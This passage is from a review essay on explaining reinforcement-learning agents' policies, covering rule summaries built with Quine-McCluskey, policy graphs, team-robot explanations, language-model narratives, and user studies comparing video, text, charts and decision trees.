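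Rows 1 and 2 differ only in whether the part is suspect, so they merge into "reach and not inspected". Rows 2 and 3 differ only in whether the robot has already inspected the part, so they merge into "reach and suspect". The algorithm can use a row in more than one merge. The two new terms contain different predicates, so they can't merge. Both have to stay, because only "reach and not inspected" covers row 1 and only "reach and suspect" covers row 3.

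The system then puts the phrases into a sentence template: "I inspect the part when it is within reach and I have not inspected it, or when it is within reach and marked as suspect."

Things get worse if some rows are missing. Suppose row 8, a suspect part that the robot has already inspected and can't reach, had never come up. Quine-McCluskey can treat such a combination as "don't care", which means that the formula may cover it if this makes the formula shorter. Row 3 could then merge with row 8 into "inspected and suspect". This is as short as "reach and suspect", so the algorithm could choose either, and the robot might tell a worker that it inspects suspect parts it cannot reach. A rule's predictions about situations the agent has never been in may therefore depend on how the algorithm breaks a tie.

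### Three questions

The question "When do you…?" works as in the example. For "What will you do when…?", the user gives the conditions, and the system finds the states that meet them and reports what the robot usually does in those states.

"Why didn't you…?" is more complicated. The system looks for states that differ from the robot's state in only a few predicates and in which the robot does take the action, then reports the difference. If the robot passed over a part in row 4, the nearest states where it inspects are row 1, which differs only in "already inspected", and row 3, which differs only in "suspect". The answer would be something like "I didn't inspect the part because I had already inspected it and it was not marked as suspect."

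The "because" in that sentence is a bit too strong. The system has found a difference between states where the robot acts and states where it doesn't, but the controller may have responded to something else. If suspect parts all came in red trays and the controller reacted to the colour, the system would still give the same answer.

If an answer would have to list more separate contexts than a set limit, the robot says only that there are too many to describe. This is better than reading out thirty clauses, but it gives the user no description of the robot's behaviour where that behaviour is most complicated. Experiments with readers are needed to find out how many clauses people can use.

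### Overstatement and understatement

A rule overstates when it covers moments in which the robot did something else. These are false positives. It understates when it leaves out moments in which the robot did take the action, and these are false negatives. The generated sentence about the inspection robot does both, because the system kept only the most frequent action in each row. It could also be made shorter, at a price:

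| Rule for inspecting | Moments covered | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach and either not yet inspected or suspect | 470 | 26 | 15 |
| Within reach and not yet inspected | 440 | 20 | 39 |
| Within reach | 860 | 401 | 0 |

The shortest rule never misses an inspection, but it's wrong nearly half the time it predicts one. The middle rule makes only 18 more mistakes than the full one, but 24 of its false negatives are second inspections of suspect parts, which a quality manager may care about most. So counting mistakes is not enough to choose between rules. A worker who reaches into the robot's space needs to know about every movement of the arm, so false negatives are dangerous for her. Someone who relies on the robot to catch defects would worry more about false positives.

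Sometimes a system should overstate on purpose. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) describes a system that guides people out of a burning building. There are fires at two spots in the central hallway, but no combination of the available predicates picks out just those spots, so the Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds no exact description. The system instead tells people that the central hallway is on fire, which is false for most of the hallway but gets them to take another route. A visitor may also find this easier to act on than the number of a conference room she has never seen.

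To find such descriptions, the system solves an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each unknown is a whole number. Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if the message uses predicate *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *c*ⱼ is the cost of that predicate, for example the length of its phrase. The system minimises

Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, subject to Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ 1 for every state *i* that the message must cover,

where *u*ᵢⱼ is 1 if predicate *j* is true in state *i*. A large penalty applies if the message also covers a state on the route people should take. Overstatement is therefore free everywhere except where it would block the way out.

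This method is also far faster. Tabrez and colleagues report that the older method takes 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates, and its running time grows exponentially with their number. Theirs took less than 50 seconds to choose among nearly 10,000. It saves time partly by computing in advance where each predicate is true and partly by accepting approximate answers, so the two methods solve slightly different problems. The approximation is safe here because the listener's goal is known, which makes it possible to judge which errors are acceptable. When someone only wants to know how a robot behaves, the system lacks that information.

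### The three case studies

Hayes and Shah tried their system on a robot that delivers parts, a controller that balances a pole and the inspection robot. They used nine, ten and six predicates respectively, which allow up to 512, 1,024 and 64 combinations of true and false. They compared the generated explanations with ones that human experts had written, allowing for the wrong actions that a trained controller sometimes takes.

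They did not test the system with any human readers, although their abstract says that it helps with "fault diagnosis by non-experts". The comparison with expert text shows that the system can produce the kind of description an expert would write. But an expert tends to describe what a sensible controller would do, so a generated sentence could match the expert's and both could still be wrong about the actual controller.

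To check the explanations without depending on experts, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, rebuilt the pole-balancing case and had a second agent act on the explanations. At each step, this agent queried the explanations with "What will you do when…?" for its current state and took the action given in the answer. If the explanations captured the original agent's behaviour, the second agent should also have been able to balance the pole.

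At first it often couldn't. In a high percentage of runs, the pole fell or the cart left the track. Climent and colleagues concluded that the ten predicates had no way to describe a pole that leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving. They added two predicates for a "stuck" pole, one for each side, and the problem went away. (They chose their own thresholds, so Hayes and Shah's version may not have had exactly this gap.)

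With twelve predicates, the agents that followed the rules succeeded in 78.16 percent of runs, and the original agents in 78.65 percent. Across runs, however, the correlation between how much the two kinds of agent moved the cart was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues found frequent deviations in individual runs and concluded that the explanations capture an agent's general strategy but may not be precise about every instance.

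The comparison also included agents at different stages of training. After 10,000 to 40,000 training steps, the rule-followers succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, while the original agents stayed below 80 percent. The rule-followers probably did better because taking the most frequent action in each state removes an agent's occasional mistakes. This makes the rules a misleading explanation, since someone who reads them will think the agent is more reliable than it is.

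### Why pole balancing gives untidy rules

In pole balancing, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of four continuous numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity. In Climent and colleagues' version, the ten predicates record only whether the pole is falling left or right, swinging back from the left or right, or standing up; whether the cart is moving left or right; and whether the cart is far left, far right or near the middle. Many combinations of predicates are impossible, so they sort the states into a few dozen groups.

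The correct push can change inside a box. Suppose the pole leans to the right and is swinging back up. If it's moving fast enough to overshoot, the cart should go left to slow it down. If it's about to stall, the cart should go right to help it up. The predicate "swinging back from the right" is true in both cases, and no other predicate covers the pole's speed. The system can only report whichever push was more common, and it may add conditions about the cart that happened to coincide with that push. The result is a string of clauses joined by "or" that don't correspond to any clear strategy. A delivery robot is easier to describe because its behaviour mostly changes when a simple fact changes, such as whether it's carrying a part.

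Narrower predicates would help, but someone has to choose the thresholds. Climent and colleagues count the pole as "standing up" when its angle is within 0.0005 of vertical. Read as radians, that is about 0.03 degrees, while the pole can lean 12 degrees before it counts as fallen, so it will hardly ever be "standing up". Their definition of "stuck", as printed, can be met only if the pole's velocity is exactly zero, so their code presumably allowed some tolerance.

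Newer methods learn the boundaries from the agent's behaviour. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions on weighted sums of several variables, so one condition can express "leaning right and swinging back too slowly". It merges neighbouring regions where similar formulas fit, and still uses Quine-McCluskey to simplify the conditions. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, it produced two rules that performed as well as the original controller.

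The rules are harder to say aloud, though. One of them sets the car's acceleration to 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9, where *x* is its position and *v* its velocity, and the conditions for applying the rule are inequalities. Six language models usually rated such rules as more interpretable than ordinary decision trees, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a survey of people for future work. An engineer could probably work with two equations, but it's hard to see how someone who wants to stand safely next to a robot could use them.

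### Who chooses the predicates

In Hayes and Shah's system, the predicates determine how much low-level detail a reader can get. If nobody defines a predicate for the cup robot's grip force, no rule will mention it. Such gaps can go unnoticed. The rules still looked reasonable without the "stuck" predicates, and Climent and colleagues found the gap only by making an agent follow the rules.

Adding every predicate that might matter doesn't work either, because more predicates mean more combinations and fewer observations of each. The 1,020 moments in the inspection robot's log average about 128 per combination with three predicates, but only about one with ten. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe this as a conflict between reliability, which needs few predicates and many observations of each state, and interpretability, which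 needs enough predicates to express what the reader wants to know. They add that the critical states are often rare, which makes the shortage of data worse.

Their solution is to let the person who wants the explanation propose the predicates. She can then look at measures of how reliable and interpretable the result is, and try again. A non-expert can do this too, though she'll probably need more attempts. The clear advantage is that she knows what her own words mean. But, like an ASQ-IT user, she may not think to ask about whatever causes the trouble.

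Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also wanted answers to go beyond the next action. The user guesses what an agent is trying to achieve, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the system uses the graph to calculate the probability that the agent will do it from a given state. The user also sets the probability above which this counts as an intention. A low threshold lets the method explain more of the agent's behaviour but makes it wrong more often. In one kitchen, an agent never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the aims the researchers had guessed, so the method couldn't explain its behaviour.

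Other researchers have tried to automate the choice. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states automatically and explain a decision by what is likely to happen next. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) group states with a method based on decision trees and show the policy as a graph with descriptions in English. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that a category found this way may need explaining too. For example, a program can split patients into "sugar high" and "sugar low" at whatever number best separates the agent's actions, and a doctor may see no reason for that number.

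Language models haven't removed the need for predicates. In *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, Tabrez (2024) complained that methods for explaining policies needed extensive hand engineering for each domain, and hoped that large pretrained models would help. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) limits the language model to translating the user's question into a database query. A separate program then summarises the matching states, using predicates that are true when a number exceeds a threshold. Because this program writes the answer, the model can't make one up, though it can still misinterpret the question.

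### Rules for teams of robots

Describing several robots takes more detail, and more of that detail can be irrelevant. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Hayes and Shah's method to teams. In one example, a drone needs help from one of two ground vehicles to rescue a victim. When they used the original method to explain when the drone rescues the victim, part of the answer was that the drone detects the victim and a ground vehicle does *not* detect the fire. The fire is irrelevant to the rescue, and the answer left out the need for cooperation.

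Boggess and colleagues fixed this by specifying which robots and predicates are relevant to each task. This also made the system much faster, because it had fewer predicates to minimise. The unfiltered version failed to answer "When" questions within an hour for the larger teams, while the filtered version took about four seconds for 19 warehouse robots. However, someone has to specify by hand what each task requires.

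They also tested the results on 116 people, which Hayes and Shah had not done. Participants answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filtered rules and 2.3 with the plain ones. In a separate comparison, they answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with a chart of which robots did which tasks in what order, and 0.9 with an animation of the same run. One question was which robots are needed to remove an obstacle. This is easier to look up in a chart than to notice during an animation, so the test favours the chart. Still, someone supervising a team of robots may well need to know this.

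These summaries assume that one policy controls the whole team. In many real teams, each robot decides for itself and sees only its own surroundings, so there may be no record of which of two tasks came first. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026; first released in 2025) represents a run as a diagram that contains only the known ordering. Suppose robot 1 does task A and then task C, robot 2 does task B and then helps with C, and robot 3 does task D alone. The diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C, but none between A and B and none to or from D.

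The answers include the same uncertainty. If a user asked when the robots do task C, the system would answer that A and B *must* be complete and that D *may* need to be. Earlier methods could not express "may", so they either left such tasks out or presented them as certain.

In the study of summaries, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly when they saw the task assignments in a table with a list of ordering rules, and 3.1 when they saw a separate flowchart for each robot. They rated the table and rules as more complete, but otherwise no better. In another study, 21 participants used the explanations to predict what the robots would do, and did significantly better on all three kinds of question than with an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method. Some questions had "maybe" as an answer, which people could hardly get right from explanations that listed only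 certain conditions.

Both studies were small, and the robots in them had only a few tasks. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the explanation of when they do a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. Summaries of whole runs stay much shorter, but each describes only one run. In the largest rescue scenario, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so the plan reported as most frequent had occurred only once.

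## Video compared directly with text and data displays

Most of the experiments described so far compared one video with another, or one set of rules with another. To test whether video teaches people more than text or charts do, researchers have to present the same agents in both forms. Two studies did this, and neither result favours video. Admoni and colleagues compared their narrative summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Pierson's master's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with displays of logged data.

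### Turning fifty episodes into a narrative

SySLLM, the method of Admoni and colleagues, starts with a log of the agent's behaviour, as Hayes and Shah's system does. In the main test, set in a small grid world called Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to pick up a key and open a locked door with it. At every step, a hand-written program produces one caption for what the agent can see, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", and another for its action, such as "pick up the key". The log stores both captions with the episode number and the reward so far.

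The captions limit what a narrative can cover, much as predicates limit what a rule can cover. If the captions leave out the colours of the doors, the language model has no evidence about whether the agent treats red doors differently. A rule system without a predicate for colour would have no rule about it, whereas a language model can make up something that sounds right. Captions would also be harder to produce for a home robot than for a grid world, whose software already records where everything is. Admoni and colleagues suggest using models that describe images, but those models' mistakes would end up in the log.

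Admoni and colleagues gave 50 captioned episodes for each Unlock agent to GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model far weaker than current ones. They described the agent's task in the prompt and asked for recurring patterns, performance figures and differences between episodes. They also asked the model to work out how far the agent can see and how this affects its decisions.

Longer logs don't fit into one prompt. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the trained agent's episodes last about 235 steps on average, so the model summarised parts of the log separately and then summarised those summaries. This method could miss a habit that shows only faintly in each part. In the second round, the model also can't check the partial summaries against the log.

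A language model writes a different text each time, so Admoni and colleagues had it write ten and chose one. A second model turned each text *T*ᵢ into a list of numbers, φ(*T*ᵢ), such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated the average of the ten lists and each text's distance from it:

*c* = (1/10) Σᵢ φ(*T*ᵢ), *d*ᵢ = ‖φ(*T*ᵢ) − *c*‖

They ranked the texts by distance from the average and took the fifth closest. Texts near the average tend to make general statements, while those far from it give more details about particular situations, so the fifth is a compromise.

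This procedure measures how much a text resembles the other nine, not how well it matches the log, so if all ten contain the same false sentence, the chosen one will too. The one complete Unlock summary that Admoni and colleagues print, about an agent with a wide field of vision, wrongly refers to "70 episodes", although the model had received 50. The prompt also included the maximum number of steps in an episode, which is 70, so the model probably confused the two numbers.

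### Checking the narratives

To check the texts, Admoni and colleagues recruited graduate students with experience training such agents. These experts watched a video of each agent, about two minutes long, and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match.

Recall is the share of an expert's claims that the SySLLM text covers. Precision is the share of the SySLLM text's claims that the expert either made or accepted when she saw them. Across eight agents, mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision was 0.839. The 2025 text reported a precision of 0.819 for six agents, before the researchers added two from Crafter. The experts didn't always notice the same things. For the Unlock agent with the wide view, the SySLLM text covered half of one expert's claims and 92 percent of another's.

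These scores are probably a little too high. The experts wrote their summaries from almost the same instructions as the model, including the request to work out the agent's field of vision, so both were likely to cover the same topics. When experts judged claims they had not made, they only had to say whether they agreed, and it is easy to agree with a plausible sentence. They also had only two minutes of video to check the claims against, which is enough to show an agent avoiding lava but not how often it fails.

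The experts all rejected the claim about checking for walls. The video could not have supported it, because the agent sees whatever is in its window and has no separate action for checking.

The model's text about an agent that chose its actions in Crafter at random is more worrying. It mentions a "poor survival strategy", a failure to learn from past mistakes and "predictable behavior". One could predict that this agent would do badly, but not what it would do next, because every action was equally likely. This text still had the highest precision of the eight, 0.929. The experts may have marked down the word "predictable", but they accepted most of the rest. A reader could easily conclude from the text that the agent had a bad plan, when it had no plan.

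The narratives can also leave out what a prospective user most needs to know. Over 500 episodes, the wide-view agent opened the door 93 percent of the time. If the 50 episodes in the log were typical, it failed in three or four of them. The summary gives the number of steps the agent needs "when successful" but no failure rate, and it reports "no evidence of the agent being stuck".

Admoni and colleagues also compared the narratives with performance figures. For example, they matched this agent's high success rate and short episodes to the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. These figures only weakly support the claim, because an agent with different habits could perform just as well. Counting how often the agent turned that way in the log would test the claim directly.

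Other researchers have compared language models' explanations with calculations of which inputs influenced an agent's decision. Belouadah, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) scored explanations on their logical consistency and their agreement with such calculations. Scores given by hand agreed strongly with those given by a language model, so checking takes less human effort. The method also compares the text with something other than the agent's visible behaviour. But the calculations can also be wrong. For instance, Huber and colleagues' saliency maps were only partly faithful to the Pac-Man agents they described.

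### Ratings and a matching task

The 192 participants in the user study did two tasks. In the first, Admoni and colleagues showed each person 120 seconds of full episodes by one Unlock agent, which either had the wide view or could see only a 3 × 3 area. Each participant then rated a written narrative and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent on eight qualities, such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. The video had 20 clips, which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had picked from 300 episodes. About half the participants saw the narrative first.

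The narratives got higher ratings for all eight qualities. The overall preference for text was also strong, averaging 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

But this test favoured the text. Somebody who has just watched an agent for two minutes will learn little from twenty more clips, but a text gives her something new. All eight statements that participants rated referred back to the first video, and one was about whether the summary provided insights "not immediately apparent from watching the demonstration video alone". The ratings are therefore good evidence that people like to have text *in addition to* video, but much weaker evidence that text can replace it, because these participants could check the text against what they had seen. Somebody choosing an agent she has never watched can't do that.

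In the second task, participants saw either only narratives or only clips. For each of three agents, including one that acted at random, they had to pick the agent that fitted the summary from three videos of about 20 seconds. Both groups did better than guessing. These are the differences between them, none of which was significant:

| Agent | Odds ratio between the two forms | p-value |
|---|---|---|
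| Wide view | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 |

The ratios fall on both sides of 1, so neither form was consistently better. The forms may still differ, because a study with about a hundred people in each group can easily miss a real difference. It could miss one where 92 percent of people were right with one form and 87 percent with the other, which is an odds ratio of 0.58.

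The possible answers were videos, so people with clips could compare one picture with another, while people with text had to imagine what the words would look like on screen. This should have given the people with clips an advantage, so a draw is a fairly good result for the text.

However, the three agents behaved so differently that a single clue could be enough to tell them apart. One went straight for the key, one followed the right-hand wall and one wandered about. Someone could pass this test without being able to predict what any of the agents would do in a room with two doors.

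For the short-sighted agent, participants with text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. They may have been confident because the description "follows the right-hand wall" is easy to look for in a video. They would probably have been just as confident if the description had been false, at least until they saw the videos.

### Reasons inferred from behaviour

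Several participants liked the text because it seemed to give the agent's reasons. One said that the agent appears to turn at random corners in the video, and added, "The summary explains why." Another called the information in the text "objective" and contrasted it with her own subjective reading of the clips.

However, the model had only captions, actions, rewards and a description of the task, with no access to the neural network that chose the actions. The reasons it gave were guesses based on behaviour, as a viewer's would be, although it had more episodes to work from than a viewer would.

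Such guesses can be right. The model wrote that the short-sighted agent's decisions depended heavily on its immediate field of vision, which is very likely true of an agent that sees nine squares. But it wrote almost the same about the wide-view agent, adding that it had to move closer to distant objects to detect them. According to Admoni and colleagues, the wide-view agent could see every square in front of it. Moving closer to objects there would have revealed nothing new, though the agent did have to turn round to find a key behind it. The instruction to work out the field of vision probably encouraged the model to report a limit in both cases.

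One participant said the text had revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. No such code existed, because the agent had learned the behaviour in training, and it still failed to open the door in 23 percent of episodes. The participant had mistaken a description of a habit for an exact rule, and would presumably expect the agent to follow it in a new building too.

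To test an explanation of this sort, researchers would have to change the supposed cause. They could widen the short-sighted agent's view, for example, and see whether it still hugged the wall. (A trained network may behave oddly when its inputs change, so the result would need some care.)

Admoni and colleagues propose attaching clips to each pattern in the text, which would let readers see what a sentence refers to. But clips that the system picks to fit a sentence will rarely show that the sentence is wrong. Readers would learn more if the system also had to search the log for exceptions.

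### Charts of logged play

Pierson asked people a wider range of questions. The thesis used Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with DQN, a method in which a neural network estimates Q-values. Pierson modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to also collect data about the agents' play, and used the data to build a second kind of explanation. A journal version, *Comparing explanations in RL*, appeared in the *Special Issue on Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots*.

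The 232 participants in the thesis study each answered questions about two of four agents, using the video, the data-based explanation or both. They had to predict an agent's next moves, say which parts of the maze mattered to it, identify what put it at risk and judge how well it played overall.

*The Atari Data Scraper* (Pierson, Ventura and Taylor, 2021) describes an earlier program that collected the kind of data such explanations can use. At every step, the program recorded the action, the reward, the Q-values and the remaining lives. It also located Ms. Pac-Man and the ghosts on the screen and calculated her distance from each ghost and each power pill. Pierson and colleagues charted these records, including those from an agent's three best and three worst games.

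One of their charts shows how far the paddle was from the ball each time the agent missed in Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball. On average, this distance fell as training went on, so the agent was improving even on the points it lost. A viewer could watch video of dozens of misses without noticing this.

In the thesis, explanations built from data led to more correct answers than videos did. One likely reason is that data can cover every game, while a video covers a few moments. For instance, a chart of Ms. Pac-Man's distance from the ghosts can show how often she is in danger.

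The questions may also have favoured data. A count of how often an agent goes left helps a user predict its next move, and a list of its scores largely shows how well it plays. Gyevnar and Towers's objection to explanations that contain the answer would apply here. This is less of a problem for a user who wants to know how well an agent plays, and she is right to prefer a list of scores to five clips. But her correct answers would not show that she also understands the agent's tactics. To see that Ms. Pac-Man lures ghosts towards a power pill before eating it, she has to know the order of events, which averages remove.

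Pierson also found that how helpful an explanation is may depend on the context. This fits the results for teams of robots, where a chart of tasks worked better than an animation for questions about which robot did what. These findings are a reason not to expect one form to work best in every context.

The result for data seems to conflict with Huber and colleagues' finding that a saliency overlay didn't significantly improve videos of the same game. Both studies gave people information from inside the agent or its log, but the overlay showed viewers a new green pattern several times a second, while a chart can combine thousands of steps in a still image. How much detail people can use may depend more on whether someone has summarised it than on how low-level it is. This is only a suggestion, because the two studies used different agents and questions.

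Charts can also misrepresent what an agent did. The first version of Pierson and colleagues' program located Ms. Pac-Man by her outline. When she was near a wall, the program sometimes treated her and the wall as one object, and her recorded position jumped away for one step. Anyone watching the game would see that she hadn't moved, but in a chart of distances the jump would look like something the agent had done. The researchers noticed the problem and changed the method.

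### Different forms with different content

Video clearly won a third comparison, the test in which Towers and colleagues had people identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's aim. The explanations concerned single decisions, not whole policies, and besides the video and the description of the agent's next action, there were two others. One was a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 steps, and the other was a saliency map. Participants also rated how easy each explanation made the task:

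| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 |

With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right. No more than nine did with any other explanation. The video was also the only explanation with which confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, so the finding that the two don't go together isn't true of every explanation. Leaving aside five answers from people who were very unconfident, accuracy rose steadily from 31 percent among the unconfident to 60 percent among the very confident.

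The video helped less when agents with different aims played similarly. Participants were right 69 percent of the time about the agent that hunted power pills and ghosts, but only 41 percent of the time about the agent that ate dots, which they most often mistook for the hunter. An agent that eats dots will also run into power pills, and a short clip doesn't show which of the two it was pursuing.

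The chart of expected rewards worked well for one aim only. In 50.5 percent of cases, participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life, but they did about as well as guessing for the other agents. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people only had to notice a minus sign.

The comparison doesn't show that video is better than text, because the video showed a whole stretch of play and the description covered only one action. Nobody can tell from a single left turn whether Ms. Pac-Man is going after dots or ghosts. A text about the same stretch might have done as well as the video, or better.

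In the other comparisons, the same problem puts video at a disadvantage. Admoni and colleagues' narratives drew on 50 whole episodes and the videos on 20 selected moments, and Pierson's data could cover far more play than a few clips. In all three studies, the form that did better on the main measure, whether preference or accuracy, also showed more of the agent's behaviour over time.

To separate the effect of form from that of content, researchers would have to compare a set of clips with a text describing exactly what the clips show. This would be a good test of form but slightly artificial, because one of the main advantages of text is that it can condense many episodes into a paragraph.

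### Liking a summary and learning from it

The preference for text in the SySLLM study does not extend to all text. *Why?* (2021) describes PolicyExplainer, a system that answers questions about an agent with pictures. All ten people who tested it preferred the pictures to text from an existing language-generation method. Four mentioned that the pictures were more succinct, and one said the text "made no sense so I gave up". A current language model would probably write more readable text. These people seem to have preferred whatever was easiest to take in, which depends on the quality of the text or picture.

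How easy a summary is to take in isn't a good measure of how much a user learns from it, though ease still matters because she will learn nothing from a summary she gives up on. The SySLLM participants strongly preferred text but did about equally well without it. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people found the chart of expected rewards the hardest to use, yet they did better with it than with the description or the saliency map. Pierson found that participants' trust in an assessment didn't directly correlate with their performance, and recommended measuring and calibrating trust and effectiveness separately. A user about to hand an agent her money may be worse off trusting it wrongly than knowing that she doesn't understand it.

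Neither Admoni and colleagues nor Pierson gave anyone an exact rule summary. The narratives described tendencies, and the other displays presented logged data. In 2018, Amir and colleagues suggested describing virtual agents in rules. All the agents in the two studies were virtual, but neither study tested that advice.

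## How much of a rule description people can use

When researchers compared video with text, the form that did better usually contained more information. Rules allow a fairer test of form, because researchers can present the same rules as a diagram, a paragraph or computer code without changing the content. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) ran such a test with the policy of a simulated self-driving car.

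### One driving policy in four formats

The car drives on a three-lane highway, and its policy is a decision tree. The reader starts at the top, answers a yes-or-no question at each fork and finds the car's action at the end of the branch. This is a smaller, invented tree of the same kind:

```
                  Car close ahead?
                 /                \
               yes                 no
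               /                     \
      Left lane free?        Already in right lane?
        /        \               /          \
      yes         no           yes           no
      /            \           /              \
  move left    slow down   speed up       move right
```

A program that turns trees into sentences with a fixed template might produce this:

> If a car is close ahead, then if the left lane is free, move left, otherwise slow down. Otherwise, if already in the right lane, speed up, otherwise move right.

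An editor could simplify the wording and indent it:

> When a car is close ahead, the agent moves left if the left lane is free and slows down if it isn't. When no car is close ahead, the agent speeds up if it is already in the right lane and moves right if it isn't.

And a programmer would write:

```
if car_close_ahead:
    if left_lane_free: move_left()
    else: slow_down()
else:
    if in_right_lane: speed_up()
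    else: move_right()
```

All four versions give the same action in every situation. For example, if another car is close ahead and the left lane is full, the agent's car slows down. In the tree, two answers lead to that action, and the reader can ignore the other half of the diagram. In the template text, the reader has to work out which "if" each "otherwise" belongs to.

The policy in the study was about twice this size, with three questions on every branch, making seven questions and eight outcomes in total. It was one of 200 highway policies that Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) had gathered from paid online workers in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. The workers saw pictures and a description of the highway, filled in a blank tree using a limited list of predicates, and then described their policy in their own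 words. So a person had written the policy, using concepts that people find natural. The simulator represents the traffic as the positions and speeds of the four nearest cars, and a policy that a neural network had learned from those numbers might not fit into a tree with three questions per branch.

Each of the 231 participants saw only one format. They first watched a one-minute video of the car, then four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose what the car would do next from five options and said how confident they were. They then answered the same four questions with the written policy in front of them, and afterwards rated how useful and easy to use the policy was.

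With the tree, participants got about 1.1 more of the four questions right in the second round than with the template text, and about 1.3 more than with the simplified text. These figures allow for how well people had done in the first round. Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ *c*·δ (with the policy) − Σ *c*·δ (without it)

Each sum is over the four questions, δ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who gets two of the four right in the first round, with a confidence of 0.6 on each question, has a first sum of zero. If she then gets all four right with a confidence of 0.8 on each, her score is 3.2. Scores can range from −8 to 8. Compared with the simplified text, the tree scored 2.5 points higher and the code 1.4 points higher.

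Although participants did better with the tree, they rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the code. They rated the tree and the two texts as easier to use than the code, and the study reports no significant difference in ease between tree and text. The format had no significant effect on how much they trusted the car.

This is good evidence that layout matters when the content stays the same. It's less clear that the texts helped at all. Everyone saw the same clips twice, and no group answered the second time without a written policy, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the clips again. The test also had only four questions, all about one policy.

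### Programming experience and a crash

The more computer science experience participants had, the smaller the advantage they gave text over computer code in their ratings of usefulness and ease of use. One participant without that experience called the code "functionally useless", and another said it made her "second guess" an answer she had already chosen.

Experience also changed how well people predicted. The simplified text did better relative to the tree and the code among people with little experience. Novices probably still predicted better with the tree than with the text, but by a smaller margin than experienced people did. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so the tree could hardly have produced the best predictions overall if it had worked only for them. The researchers asked participants to estimate their own experience and didn't test their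 skills.

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the same results and includes more of the participants' comments. One participant who struggled with the tree wanted "animated instructions on the original video to show the rules". Another ignored the text, preferring to rely on what they had seen in the video. These participants wanted help connecting the video to the rules.

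In half of the experiment's conditions, the first video ended with the car reaching a finish line, and in the other half it ended with a crash. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the car succeed had a more favourable attitude to it, but they did not rate the explanation as more useful or easier to use, and they were no better at predicting the car's actions. The effect on trust was unclear because the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

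The reaction to the crash is more than bias. A decision tree lists what the car does but not how often this ends badly, so a buyer who has seen a crash knows something important that she couldn't learn from the seven questions. Still, a single video is a poor basis for guessing how often crashes happen.

### Which details slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, kept the format the same and varied the rules. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited particular aliens. A typical rule was that if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, the alien should get dairy or vegetables. The study used aliens so that people wouldn't draw on what they already knew about food or illness.

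For each question, participants predicted what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or said whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different. In six experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of items in each rule's result (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times).

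A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to treat as a unit. For instance, the rules for an inspection robot might define a "priority part" as one that is suspect or comes from a new supplier, and then use that term in the rule "the robot inspects priority parts within reach". The alternative is to write out the combination wherever it's needed, as in "the robot inspects parts within reach that are suspect or come from a new supplier".

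These are the estimated effects, with the figure for medicine first and the one for food second:

| Change | Extra seconds for a right answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 and 5.9 | Not significant |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in place | 13.0 and 7.9 | Not significant |
| One more rule | 1.2 and 1.0 | Not significant |
| One more item in each rule's result | 2.4 and 1.6 | Not significant |
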